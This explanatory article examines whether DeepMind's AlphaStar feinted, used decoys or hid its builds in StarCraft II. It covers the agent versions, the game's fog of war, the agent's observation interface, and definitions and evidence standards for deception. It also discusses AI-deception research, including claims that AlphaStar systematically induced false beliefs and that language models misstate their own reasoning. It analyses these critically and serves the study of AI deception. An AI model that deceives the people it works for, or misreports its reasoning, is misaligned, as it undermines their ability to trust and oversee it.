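# Did AlphaStar feint, use decoys or hide its builds in StarCraft II?

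## What was AlphaStar, and which versions played which opponents?

AlphaStar is a program that plays StarCraft II, Blizzard Entertainment's science-fiction strategy game. DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, announced it in January 2019, a month after it had beaten two professional players in private matches. By the end of October, a later version had reached Grandmaster, the top league on Blizzard's official server, and DeepMind had published the result in *Nature*. Surveys of deception in AI systems have since cited AlphaStar as a program that learned to feint, meaning that it threatened one place to draw the opponent away from another. But several programs were called AlphaStar, and they played under different rules against different people, so any claim about what AlphaStar did needs to specify the version.

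### The game

In StarCraft II, two players act at the same time on the same map, without taking turns, and professionals issue more than 300 commands a minute. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, usually at opposite ends of the map. The workers collect minerals and a gas called vespene, which the player spends on more workers, buildings and an army. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, the paper with which DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to AI researchers, write that to win, a player must collect resources, construct production buildings, amass an army and destroy all the opponent's buildings. A player can also concede by leaving the game. Games last from a few minutes to an hour.

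The steps all draw on the same resources. Spending minerals on workers now will allow a bigger army in five minutes, provided the opponent doesn't attack before then. Each base's resources also run out eventually, so in a longer game both sides have to build and defend new bases. Players call this management of the economy "macro" and the handling of individual units, mostly in a fight, "micro".

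In StarCraft II, basic buildings unlock advanced ones, and each advanced building lets a player make a few more kinds of unit. Those units counter one another roughly as in rock-paper-scissors, so an army that would crush one opponent can lose badly to another. Players therefore benefit from learning early what their opponent is making and from hiding their own plans.

The rules make both possible. Under the fog of war, players see enemy units and buildings only within sight of their own, so they scout by sending a unit to see what the opponent is building or where the army is. Unlike a chess player, who can see every piece, a StarCraft player is unsure for most of the game what the opponent has. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) classes the two-player game as zero-sum and partially observable, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss and that each has to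 infer what the other is doing from limited information.

### The Protoss and their units

Players choose one of three races: the human Terrans, the alien Zerg or the alien Protoss. Each race has its own units, buildings and style of play, and professionals tend to specialise in one. AlphaStar's games against professionals in December 2018 were all Protoss against Protoss.

Protoss units are expensive and individually strong, and all have shields that regenerate, according to *Protoss*, a page in the player-maintained encyclopedia Liquipedia. Most Protoss buildings have to stand near a Pylon, a cheap structure that supplies power. After an upgrade, new soldiers can also "warp in" beside any Pylon instead of walking out of the building that trained them, so a player with a Pylon near the enemy base can bring reinforcements there within seconds.

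The basic military building, the Gateway, trains the Stalker, which shoots ground and air targets and can teleport a short distance after an upgrade called Blink. A fast player can use Blink to pull damaged Stalkers out of a fight one at a time. The Gateway also trains the Sentry, a support unit that creates temporary barriers called Force Fields, which can block a ramp or split an army in two. Once the player has built a Dark Shrine, the Gateway can train the Dark Templar, a cloaked melee unit that does heavy damage with each hit. An opponent who can't detect cloaked units can't target a Dark Templar and may lose a whole line of workers to one.

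The Robotics Facility produces machines. The Observer is a small, unarmed, cloaked flyer that scouts and reveals other cloaked units. The Warp Prism carries troops by air and can switch into a mode in which it works like a Pylon, so that soldiers can warp in around it. The Immortal is a heavily protected walker that does extra damage to armoured targets. Stalkers count as armoured, so the fan-written StarCraft Wiki advises against attacking Immortals with them. The Disruptor, which requires another building, launches a ball of energy that damages everything in an area when it goes off, though an attentive player can move most of an army out of the way.

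The Stargate makes aircraft. Liquipedia's *Heart of the Swarm/New Units* introduces the Oracle as a unit for harassment, which means small raids meant to do direct damage, usually to workers. The Phoenix is a fast flyer that is good for scouting, and its Graviton Beam lifts a ground unit into the air, where it cannot fight back.

A scout who sees a Stargate therefore knows that Oracles or Phoenixes may follow, and a Dark Shrine is a more urgent discovery. A player could build either one purely for show, but it would use up resources. *LLM-PySC2* (2024), which describes a StarCraft II test bed for language models, lists the cost of a Stargate as 150 minerals and 150 gas, and that of a Stalker as 125 minerals and 50 gas.

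### How DeepMind trained it

Every version began by imitating people. The neural network for the 2019 agents was trained on 971,000 replays (recorded games) by players in the top 22%, learning to predict each human action from what had happened so far (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The network then played many more games, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards whatever made winning more likely, with a main reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its opponents were other versions of itself, in what DeepMind called a league. Some league members, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the others. The league for the December 2018 agents ran for 14 days. The league for the 2019 agents ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players.

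### The versions

The table lists the five programs that played people in public or in reported tests. Three of them, all from the summer of 2019, played on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which matches players of similar strength.

| Version | Opponents | Races, map and game version | View and action limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 agents | TLO, then MaNa | Protoss v Protoss, one map, 4.6.2 | No camera limit, looser cap on actions | Won 5-0 and 5-0 |
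| Camera prototype, January 2019 | MaNa | Protoss v Protoss | Camera view | Lost one live game |
| AlphaStar Supervised | Battle.net players, 30 games per race | All three races, four maps, 4.9.3 | Camera view, 22 actions per 5 seconds | Average rating 3,699 |
| AlphaStar Mid | Battle.net players, 60 games per race | As above | As above | Top 0.5% of players |
| AlphaStar Final | Battle.net players, 30 games per race | As above | As above | 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran, 5,835 as Zerg |

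DeepMind limited its first agents to Protoss to save training time, and trained them only for games against other Protoss players on one map, Catalyst LE. The first opponent described in *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's blog post of 24 January announcing the program, was Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO for the esports organisation Team Liquid. TLO was a top professional Zerg player. He had also reached Grandmaster level with Protoss, so he was a strong opponent, though not at his best. AlphaStar won all five games.

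After another week of training, AlphaStar played TLO's team-mate Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist whom DeepMind placed among the ten strongest Protoss players. It beat him 5-0 as well, on 19 December. The MaNa series is a much better measure of AlphaStar's strength than the TLO series.

Even in the December matches, AlphaStar was several agents. DeepMind drew them, without replacement, from the most effective mixture of strategies that the league had found, so TLO and MaNa each faced a succession of agents with different strategies. This made it harder for them to spot a habit in one game and punish it in the next. A manoeuvre in one December game is therefore evidence about one agent, and only weak evidence about the others.

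DeepMind wrote that the matches took place "under professional match conditions" and without game restrictions. This was true of the game's rules but less true of the contest, because the agents could see every visible part of the map at once without moving a camera. They averaged about 280 actions a minute, well below MaNa's 390 and TLO's 678, and reacted after 350 milliseconds on average. Five days later, however, DeepMind added a clarification to its chart that TLO's figure was so high partly because of rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes exceeded those of both men. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported that autumn that critics had called the fight unfair because the agents' speed and precision were beyond human reach. If an agent can win fights through sheer control of its units, its victories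 are weaker evidence that it outwitted anyone.

DeepMind then trained a prototype that had to move a camera and could see details only of what was on its screen. After seven days of training, its internal rating was above 7,000, almost level with the version that needed no camera. DeepMind took this as a sign that the December wins had come from better decisions and not from the wider view. The only public test of that explanation was the live exhibition game of 24 January, which the prototype lost to MaNa. One loss by such a briefly trained prototype is only weak evidence against DeepMind's explanation.

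AlphaStar went online in July 2019. Blizzard's notice to players, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, invited them to opt in to matches against it in Europe. They would not know which opponent was AlphaStar, the games would affect their ratings as usual, and AlphaStar would not learn from them. It now played as and against all three races, on the maps Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. It used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a second post with the same short title, dated 30 October, explained that camera moves counted towards this limit. The game's own counter ignores camera moves, but it could register up to three actions where the limit counted one, because a single agent action combined a selection, an ability and a target.

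TLO, who had joined the project by then, helped set these limits. He is also a co-author of the *Nature* paper, which includes his statement that playing the new version "feels very fair" and very different from the show match in January. He knew the program better than almost any other professional, but he was no longer independent of the project.

DeepMind tested three snapshots of the same training run online. AlphaStar Supervised had learned only by imitating human replays, which was enough to rank it above 84% of players. AlphaStar Mid had also trained in the league for 27 days, and AlphaStar Final for the full 44 days. Blizzard measures players' strength with a Match Making Rating (MMR), which works much like a chess rating. The test of AlphaStar Mid ended early, while its rating was still rising, because players had noticed three accounts with exactly the same number of games over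 a similar period. For AlphaStar Final, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and calculated the ratings itself using Blizzard's statistical model. To check the method, it ran the same calculation on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, compared with the average of 6,336 reported by Battle.net.

AlphaStar Final won 61 of its 90 games: 25 of 30 as Protoss, and 18 of 30 each as Terran and Zerg. Its ratings put it above 99.8% of roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told *Nature* (in a news article reprinted by *Scientific American*) that the program was still well short of a world champion and was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the blind test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it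 repeatedly.

The online games are also less useful as a check on the December games than their number suggests. Only 14 of AlphaStar Final's 90 games were Protoss against Protoss, the match-up that TLO and MaNa had played, and it won 11 of them. None took place on Catalyst LE. DeepMind released the replays of every online game with the paper, and had already released those of the ten December games and the live loss.

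## What did the fog of war hide, and what could AlphaStar see?

A feint works only if the opponent sees the threat but not what else the player is doing, and a hidden build works only if the opponent doesn't see the building in time. Whether AlphaStar could do either depends on what the game hid from each side. AlphaStar and its opponents did not have the same view, and the difference was largest in the December 2018 games.

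### Three kinds of ground

For each player, the game divides the map into ground the player has never seen, ground the player has seen but cannot see now, and ground within sight of the player's own units or buildings. In *Game Guide*, part of Blizzard's official introduction to StarCraft II, Nebu describes unexplored ground as dark on the player's map and explored ground out of current sight as greyed out.

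The fog of war hides the most in areas a player has not yet explored. The map shows none of the buildings in an enemy base that the player has not scouted. The terrain is usually visible, because total darkness occurs only in the campaign and on custom maps, according to the code of a StarCraft II programming library on docs.rs. Players also usually know where the opponent started, so they can seldom hide the location of their own main base.

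In the greyed-out areas, the map still shows buildings the player has already seen, but not enemy troop movements or new buildings. The player sees an old picture, called a snapshot in the game's interface for programs. According to docs.rs' *Enum sc2::DisplayType*, a page of documentation for another library, the real unit may by now be in a different place or state.

A scout's information therefore goes out of date. If a scout sees two Gateways in a Protoss base and then dies, the map keeps showing two Gateways, and a Dark Shrine built beside them a minute later stays hidden until another unit sees it. Armies are even easier to hide, because the map keeps no snapshot of troops that move out of sight.

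Players can see any ordinary enemy unit within their current sight, but some terrain blocks sight. Troops at the bottom of a ramp cannot attack enemies at the top unless their side can see up there. Patches of smoke or undergrowth hide whatever is inside them from anyone outside. Nebu gives the example of a Protoss player who hides a Pylon in smoke and uses it to warp in soldiers for an attack on the enemy base. Players call a building placed far from home and close to the enemy a proxy.

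An opponent can detect even a well-hidden proxy indirectly, because the resources spent on it didn't go into the player's main base. If the opponent scouts that base and finds fewer buildings than the player's economy should have produced, they can guess that the rest are elsewhere. Similarly, if the army isn't at home, they can guess that it is somewhere else on the map.

Two structures reduce what the fog hides. A Terran sensor tower marks units in the fog with a red exclamation mark, which warns the player that something is coming without identifying it. There were no sensor towers in the December series, because both sides played Protoss. On some maps, a Xel'Naga tower gives a wide view to whichever player keeps a unit next to it.

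### Cloaks and false images

Cloaking hides a unit even on ground that the opponent can see. A cloaked unit appears only as a faint shimmer until a detector, such as an Observer, reveals it. Detectors also expose burrowed and hallucinated enemies, according to the StarCraft Wiki on Fandom.

Cloaking hides Dark Templar but not the Dark Shrine required to produce them, so a surprise attack with them depends on the fog of war hiding the Shrine beforehand. Cloaking also makes it hard for players to know whether their plans are still secret, since a cloaked Observer can watch them when they have no detector nearby.

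The Sentry can create a hallucination, a false image of a Protoss unit that moves like the real one but does no damage. It is the closest thing the Protoss have to a purpose-built decoy.

### What AlphaStar Final received

AlphaStar Final did not look at a picture of the game. At each step it received a structured description, whose contents Vinyals and colleagues set out in a table at the end of the *Nature* paper. The description had four parts:

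- a list of up to 512 entities, meaning units, buildings and other objects, with details such as type, owner, health, position and current orders;
- a 128 by 128 grid of the map, showing the height of the ground, who owned what, where units were under attack and which places the agent could currently see;
- data about the players, including the agent's own resources and those enemy upgrades that a human would know about;
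- the position of the camera and the time in the game.

The interface generally hid whatever the game would hide from a human player. Enemy units in the fog did not appear in the list, but enemy buildings the agent had already seen stayed in it, marked as snapshots.

For enemy units that were in sight but outside the camera's view, the list gave only the owner, the position and the display type, which distinguishes a live sighting from a snapshot. The agent could tell that an enemy unit was there, much as a human can from a dot on the minimap, but it had to move the camera to find out whether the unit was a worker or an Immortal. It could therefore briefly mistake a few cheap units outside the camera's view for something more dangerous.

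Cloaked enemies appeared in the list only when they were in the camera's view. Even then, most of their details were missing unless the agent had a detector in range.

The camera covered a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units. Camera moves counted towards the action limit, so looking at one place left the agent fewer actions to use elsewhere. The agent also decided in advance when it would next observe the game. Vinyals and colleagues report that this wait averaged 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds, so the agent might react late to something unexpected. About another 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action.

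The interface gave AlphaStar some information that a human has to infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy unit and the time until that unit could attack again. It also listed objects that other objects covered up, so the agent received each aircraft in a tight cluster as a separate entry, while a human can miscount them. Tricks that rely on a cluttered screen would therefore have worked badly against AlphaStar, but tricks that rely on the fog would have worked as usual.

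The agent could also select its own units anywhere on the map, and outside the camera's view it could target locations more precisely than a person can. The paper reports that the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities, because it had learned from human play. The paper cites TLO's statement as support, but that statement describes how the agent felt to play against and does not mention either ability.

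Neither AlphaStar nor its human opponents could see what the other side was seeing. The grid showed only the agent's own field of view. If the agent built something in a far corner, it had no direct way to know whether the enemy had noticed. It could react to an enemy scout that came into view, but not to a cloaked Observer it had failed to detect. During training, the estimate of who was winning used the opponent's observations, but AlphaStar did not use that estimate in its games against people.

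### Were hallucinations marked as false?

The table of observations includes "hallucination" among the attributes an entity could have. The agent would have needed this label to tell its own real units from the copies its Sentries had made, so its inclusion does not prove that the interface exposed every enemy hallucination. The table does not show whether an enemy hallucination carried the label before a detector revealed it.

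The interface probably didn't show AlphaStar which units were undetected hallucinations, though the paper does not confirm this. A human can't tell them from real units, and the general rule suggests that the interface withheld the same information from the agent.

The answer affects what AlphaStar could have learned about decoys, because it trained against other agents with the same interface. If the label had exposed every hallucination to them, a hallucinated army would have fooled no agent in the league, and the agents would have had little reason to send one in training. If the label followed the general rule, agents could use hallucinations as decoys in training, just as human players can against each other.

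### Remembering what had gone out of sight

A player who saw eight Stalkers walk into the fog a minute ago knows that they are still out there. AlphaStar's list of entities no longer included them, so the agent needed another way to take them into account. It used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that carries information from one step to the next.

At each step, the agent's network turned the current observation into numbers and combined them with an internal state kept from earlier steps. It then updated that state and used the result to choose an action, so the choice could depend on everything the agent had observed and done since the start of the game.

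What the state kept was determined by training, which adjusted the network's weights, and not by a programmer. If keeping a trace of a Dark Shrine seen two minutes earlier helped the network predict what a human would do next or, later in training, helped it win, training would tend to strengthen the weights that preserved the trace. Information that didn't help could be lost.

This kind of memory can be incomplete or wrong. The published design has no separate record of where each enemy unit was last seen, and no explicit estimate of what the fog contains. The memory is also hard to inspect. A replay file stores the players' commands, which the game reruns to reproduce the match. The replay shows what AlphaStar did and which enemy units it could see, but not what its internal state held at the time. A viewer can only infer from AlphaStar's behaviour where it expected the enemy army to be,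 or where it expected the enemy to be looking.

### The December agents had no screen to move

The December 2018 agents needed no camera and were, in DeepMind's words, "effectively playing with a zoomed out view of the game". The table compares them with the human players and the later version of AlphaStar.

| | Human player | December 2018 agents | AlphaStar Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy troops in the fog | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
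| Visible enemy unit, off screen | A dot on the overview map | Full details | Owner, display type and position |
| Visible enemy unit, on screen | The unit itself | Full details (no screen) | Full details |
| Cost of looking elsewhere | A camera move | None | One action from the limit |

The December agents saw the whole map at once, but under the usual fog of war, as Korzekwa (2019) points out in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. The common description of them as having seen the whole map can therefore mislead. DeepMind likewise noted that the agent could not access MaNa's view. Like a human player, the agents could not see an unscouted building, so they had the same reasons to scout and to hide things.

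The December agents had an advantage in attention. Human players have to look at a place to learn the details of what is happening there, so they must keep deciding where to look, which DeepMind called managing an "economy of attention". The agents already had those details and could switch to a place when it was useful to act there. DeepMind argued that its agents did something similar to humans because they "switched context" about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as MaNa and TLO, but that figure measures how often the agents changed where they acted, not how much they could see.

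Rick Korzekwa, who studied the games for the research group AI Impacts, thought this advantage was probably significant. The agents spent no actions on looking around and could more easily control units in several places at once, which they did very effectively against MaNa.

### How much did the camera cost?

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the camera by comparing two agents, one with a camera and one without, that had learned only by imitating human replays. Both played the game's built-in "Elite" bot, which DeepMind had earlier placed at around the level of a human in Gold, the third-lowest of the seven leagues. The agent without a camera won 96% of its games, and the agent with one won 87%.

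This shows that the camera made the game harder, but not that it made the agent easier to distract. An agent with a camera also has to spend actions on moving it, and may make worse decisions because it sees less detail. Gold-level opponents are also a poor test of distraction. Neither agent had league training, which may close much of the gap, since the camera prototype of January 2019 came close to the internal rating of the version without a camera. That rating did not measure how well the prototype would cope with a professional who kept attacking it in several places.

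TLO's statement in the *Nature* paper is more direct evidence. He wrote of the later version with the limited camera that "when I multi-task it doesn't always catch everything at the same time". He found its control excellent and precise but not superhuman, and thought it better than humans in some respects and worse in others. His statement was included to show that the matches were fair, and a human-like weakness supported that claim. Still, TLO knew how professionals overload one another, and one would expect a limited camera to produce this weakness.

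Korzekwa also thought the camera prototype that lost to MaNa in January seemed less able than the December agents to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its forces. He connected this with memory, since the prototype had to remember what was happening outside its camera view, while the December agents could see it all the time. But the prototype had also trained only half as much as the agents that beat MaNa, so the camera may not have been the only cause.

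### What this means for distractions

A distraction can draw away the opponent's attention or their army. A player busy saving workers from two Oracles may not notice an attack on another base until it is too late. Or the player may notice the attack but still lose the base, because the army has gone to deal with the Oracles and can't get back in time.

The December agents were very unlikely to lose track of one fight while watching another because they received the details of both, although the number of actions they could take was limited. But their armies could be in only one place at a time, so a visible threat could pull them out of position while the opponent's main force waited in the fog.

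TLO and MaNa were vulnerable to both kinds of distraction. Each could watch only one screen at a time, while AlphaStar could fight on several fronts without looking away from any of them. Any attack in two places strained their attention, whether or not AlphaStar had learned to do it for that reason.

There are reasons to doubt that AlphaStar had learned to distract its opponents on purpose. In the league, the December agents practised against opponents that also had no screen to move, so an attack that worked only by overloading a person's attention would have gained them little there. They might have picked up the habit from the human replays they first imitated, since distraction does work on people. But if MaNa or TLO missed something while AlphaStar was raiding his workers, that alone is poor evidence of a feint, because the raid may have been ordinary harassment that also happened to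 distract him.

This changed with AlphaStar Final. Its training opponents also had cameras and limited actions, so an attack that split their attention could help win games. TLO saw more diverse strategies after DeepMind tightened the limit on actions. He told Rock Paper Shotgun, a games website, that the earlier style had been "a little bit degenerate", often favouring a single unit and ending the game with one perfectly executed attack. He was talking about the action limit, not the camera, and more varied strategies aren't necessarily deceptive. But if AlphaStar ever learned to divert an opponent's attention rather than their army, the 2019 online games are more likely to show it than the December series.

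## What would count as a feint, a decoy or a hidden build, and what would prove one?

Players use the word "feint" loosely. A player who marches an army towards a base and then turns back may have been bluffing, or may have met more defenders than the army could beat, and the two look the same to a viewer. Telling them apart requires definitions based on what a replay can show, and a way to judge how much each kind of evidence proves.

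### Showing the false and hiding the true

Computer scientists who write deceptive planning programs often borrow a theory from the military strategists Bell and Whaley. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the theory, which defines deception as "the distortion of perceived reality". It can be achieved only through simulation, which shows something false, or dissimulation, which hides something true. *Demystifying Deception Technology* (2018) lists three variants of simulation (mimicking, inventing and decoying) and three of dissimulation (masking, repackaging and dazzling).

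Feints and decoys are forms of simulation because they show the opponent a threat or target that matters less than it appears to. A hidden build is a form of dissimulation, closest to masking, which *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (2020) describes as hiding or erasing crucial information to escape detection.

In practice the two overlap. *Beyond the Spell* (2024), a logical analysis of misdirection in magic, proves that a magician who simulates something false also conceals the truth if the spectator observes and believes the false thing. A successful feint at the front of a base therefore also hides the attack at the back. It still counts as a feint because the player deliberately displayed the threat at the front.

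The categories apply to movement as well as speech. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play a Minecraft version of Among Us, a game in which two secret "imposters" try to kill six crewmates without being found out. They classed an imposter pretending to do chores as repackaging, running away after a kill as masking, and reporting their own victim's body as decoying.

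### What to look for in a replay

A feint is a visible threat made in one place to draw the opponent's forces or attention away from the real action. A replay of a feint should show a force coming into the opponent's sight near something worth defending, then holding back from the full attack it seemed about to make. It should also show a separate action, elsewhere or soon afterwards, that takes advantage of the defenders' absence.

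US Army doctrine defines "feint" more narrowly. *FM 3-13.4* (2019), the Army's manual on deception, uses the word only for an offensive action that makes contact with the enemy, and calls a similar show of force without contact a "demonstration". Here, both count as feints.

A decoy is a unit or building shown or sacrificed so that the opponent responds to it instead of to something more important. The replay should show the opponent committing something to the decoy, such as shots, time or the wrong kind of unit, without responding to the more important thing. A hallucination isn't automatically a decoy, because players often hallucinate a Phoenix just to scout.

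A hidden build is a technology, building or army composition that a player takes steps to keep out of the opponent's sight until it is time to use it. Being unseen isn't enough, because the fog hides so much of StarCraft that almost every game would then contain a hidden build. The replay has to show the player hiding it, for example by building far from the usual place, killing a scout on its way in, or holding finished units back from where the opponent would see them.

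Feints also have a formal account, which Liu and Peng (2024) worked out mainly for boxing in *Feint Behaviors and Strategies*. They divide an attack into reaching out, landing the blow and drawing back, and they build a feint from parts of that sequence so that it resembles a half-finished attack. They write that a feint on its own is "meaningless" because it earns no reward, and that it makes sense only when followed by an attack that does. Their program scores the two together, giving a small weight to any reward during the feint and a large weight to rewards during the follow-up.

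The timing has to be right as well. If boxer A feints and boxer B defends, the feint works when

t(B's defence ends) < t(A's real blow lands) < t(B's own blow lands).

The feint fails if it is so short that A's real punch arrives while B is still defending, or so long that B hits first. Timing also matters in StarCraft, but there the real attack has to arrive after the defenders have left and before they can get back. A viewer can measure this timing. A threat with no follow-up, or with one that comes after the defenders have returned, is a poor candidate for a feint.

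Liu and Peng also tried their method on a strategy-game test bed that they call AlphaStar, where they added their own feints to 888 regular policies. Because the researchers added these feints themselves, the results are not evidence that DeepMind's agents had learned any.

### A ladder of evidence

*Military Deception* (2012), a manual for the US armed forces, sums up deception planning as "See, Think, Do": what the target sees, what it concludes, and what it then does. The deception has to make the target act, or fail to act, in a way that helps the deceiver, not just believe the false story.

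The same analysis works for StarCraft, except that a replay doesn't show what the player was thinking. The scale of evidence below therefore relies on what a viewer can observe, and it adds two levels that require evidence a single game can't provide.

| Rung | Feint or decoy | Hidden build | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | A force or building appears where it could threaten or tempt | A building or army stands out of the way | One replay |
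| Sight | The opponent had it in view | The opponent did not have it in view before its use | One replay, from the opponent's side |
| Response | The opponent answered the wrong thing | The opponent failed to prepare | One replay, plus judgement or the player's own account |
| Gain | The real action did better because of the response | The surprise did more damage than an expected attack would have | One replay can suggest it; comparison has to show it |
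| Recurrence | The same agent does it again in similar positions | The same agent hides things again | Many games |
| Sensitivity | The agent does it less when the opponent can also see the real action | The agent stops hiding things from an opponent who can see everything | Control over the agent, or its training |

A march that never came into the opponent's view was not a feint, even if it looked like one to the audience, because an enemy "cannot register or respond to what it cannot see" (*FM 3-13.4*). This is easy to check, but commentators can forget to do so because they usually watch both players at once. The check is less conclusive with human opponents, who may not notice a unit that is in view on the map.

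The opponent's response is harder to judge. A player who sends half an army to meet a large force has not necessarily made a mistake, even if the force then leaves. What matters is what the player could have known at the time. Liu and colleagues describe a method for this from Masters and Sardina, who study route planning. They imagine a naive observer who estimates, from the steps taken so far, how likely each destination is. A step is deceptive if the real destination does not look more likely than every alternative, or in symbols, if for some other goal

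P(real goal | steps seen) ≤ P(other goal | steps seen).

One could similarly ask which base a player with MaNa's view would have expected an army to attack. But in route planning, the researcher chooses the real destination in advance, whereas DeepMind gave AlphaStar only a reward for winning. A viewer therefore has to infer the "real" target from what happened next, and can easily label an attack as a feint just because it failed.

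The opponent's own account helps show whether a deception worked. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies could read coded German messages, and they concluded that one of their deceptions had worked when they learned that German troops were still in Norway. For AlphaStar's games, the nearest equivalent is a player's explanation of what he thought was about to happen.

It is hard to tell from a single replay why AlphaStar gained an advantage. If its main army wins a fight while some defenders are away, their absence may have decided the fight, or AlphaStar may have won anyway through its control of its units. Telling which would require comparing similar fights in which the defenders stayed.

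In the December series, it was almost impossible to test whether an agent repeated a behaviour, because neither TLO nor MaNa faced the same agent twice. AlphaStar Final's 30 games with each race offer a better chance. Even a regular habit wouldn't prove a feint, though, because an agent that began by imitating people might repeat the movements of a feint whether or not they helped it.

That is why the ladder needs sensitivity as its top rung. Testing it takes care because AlphaStar's observations did not include its opponent's view. Lifting the fog for the opponent mid-game would not at first change what AlphaStar observed or how it chose actions. A useful test during a game has to change something the agent can detect, for instance by placing an enemy scout in plain view beside a new building. Another option is to train agents against opponents who see the whole map and check whether the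 behaviour disappears.

This second test suits hidden builds, which are pointless against an opponent who sees everything. It is less decisive for feints, which can fool an opponent who sees them clearly, as they do in boxing. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a test that suits feints better. In its small war game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the defender knows which. The defender either holds its position or retreats. The attacker sees this and decides whether to attack, which benefits it only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points for not being attacked, and 1 point for holding if strong or retreating if weak.

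The defender's best policy is to always hold. The attacker, who knows that most defenders are strong, then attacks only those that retreat. A weak defender who holds is bluffing, and earns 2 points instead of the 1 it would get by retreating. If the attacker were never going to attack, whatever the defender did, the weak defender would do better to retreat, earning 3 points instead of 2. The bluff is worthwhile only when it can change what the attacker does, so Sahbane and his co-authors conclude that the defender holds to prevent the attack.

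The same question applies to a suspected feint: would the agent still send the threat if the opponent's army were certain to be out of position anyway? If it would, the threat served some other purpose. To find out, a researcher would have to fix the opponent's behaviour and retrain the agent, and neither is possible with a replay.

### Does a feint require an intention?

Park, Goldstein and colleagues write in *AI Deception* (2023) that AlphaStar sent forces to an area as a distraction even when it had "no intention of launching an attack there". Troop movements can't establish that lack of intention, because the same march could be a bluff, an attack that the agent later gave up, or a change of position with no settled purpose. The replay doesn't record the state of the network that ordered the march.

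Watching a game more closely may not show whether a march was a feint, because a march good enough to fool a professional during the game can also fool a viewer afterwards. Liu and Peng, for example, build their feints from pieces of real attacks so that opponents will mistake them for real ones. It is also unclear whether AlphaStar had a definite intention, because the published design includes no separate record of where the network planned to attack.

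Park and colleagues can reply that their definition of deception doesn't require an intention. They define it as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" for the sake of some outcome other than the truth, and they add that the AI need not literally have beliefs or goals. They look for a regular pattern of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human. In an appendix, they argue that the false beliefs in their examples can't all be coincidences, because they are systematically connected with outcomes that the systems' training or functioning promoted. They also think that some AI systems may have beliefs and goals, if a belief is defined by the role it plays and not by what it is made of, but their definition doesn't depend on this.

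Whaley's definition was stricter than that of Park and colleagues. According to *Demystifying Deception Technology*, he counted a misperception as deception only if someone else had induced it intentionally. Replays alone would probably never settle whether AlphaStar feinted by that standard, though enough of them could settle it by the standard of Park and colleagues.

Their reply is a good one, but it makes a single striking game much less useful as evidence, because one game can't show that anything was systematic. The condition about "some outcome other than the truth" is also always met in StarCraft, since every move is made to win, not to tell the truth. And opponents hold false beliefs in every game because of the fog. To apply the definition meaningfully, one would have to show that AlphaStar caused more false beliefs than ordinary play does, or caused them where they were especially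 useful.

Access to an agent can provide better evidence of its purposes, though not certainty. Ahn and colleagues had their imposters write a line about the intent behind their moves, hidden from the other players. Two of the researchers identified 23 kinds of deception in 48 game logs, and the team then varied the agents' memory, planning, reflection and prompts over 192 matches to see how their play changed. AlphaStar wrote no such notes, and they might have been wrong even if it had. Park and colleagues point out that language models often give false explanations of their own reasoning.

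### Hard cases

If an army crosses the map, comes within sight of the enemy's defences and goes home, the simplest explanation is that the attack looked unwinnable. The order of events can help distinguish an abandoned attack from a feint. If the army turned back just after it first saw a strong defence, and nothing else was happening, it probably abandoned an attack. A feint is more plausible if a second force set out for another base before the first army met the enemy. An agent might also benefit either way, by attacking if the defence is weak and keeping the defenders busy if it is strong. In that case, the question of whether it meant to attack may have no answer.

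Raids on workers that also pull the enemy army home are just as ambiguous. A raid counts as harassment if the damage it does is enough to explain it. It starts to look like a feint if the raiders kill little but stay in danger anyway, and the agent's main army regularly attacks while the defenders are chasing the raiders. A rough overlap between raids and attacks proves little, because a player who raids constantly will often be raiding when a battle starts.

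An attack on several fronts can overwhelm an opponent without deceiving them. If AlphaStar attacks two bases with forces that could destroy either, the opponent is right to believe that both are in danger. The Army manual's term for this effect is a "diversion", which draws the enemy's attention and forces away from the main operation and can be a real attack. One of the attacks could arguably be called a feint only if it was much weaker than it looked and the opponent defended against it as though it were the main one.

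An enemy scout might see AlphaStar building a Stargate, which AlphaStar then cancels once the scout has gone. Because of the fog of war, the opponent's map keeps showing the Stargate until another unit looks. If the opponent prepares for aircraft that never come, the Stargate has had the effect of a decoy. But AlphaStar may have cancelled it because the surprise was spoiled, or because it needed the resources for something else. To choose between these explanations, one would check across many games whether AlphaStar cancelled buildings more often after a scout had seen them, and what it built instead. If AlphaStar repeatedly started a Stargate in plain view of a scout and cancelled it as soon as the scout left, that would be stronger evidence of a decoy.

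An opponent may lose to Dark Templar without ever having looked for a Dark Shrine. If the Shrine stood in the main base among the other buildings, the fog hid it, and AlphaStar did nothing extra to conceal it. Whaley's definition excludes such cases because it does not count misperceptions that people bring on themselves. A Shrine in a remote corner of the map is a better candidate for a hidden build, especially if AlphaStar also killed the scouts that came near it. Even an ordinary position could be suspicious if, over many games, the agent built its Shrine there mainly against opponents who had stopped scouting.

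## Who said that AlphaStar feinted, and what did DeepMind report?

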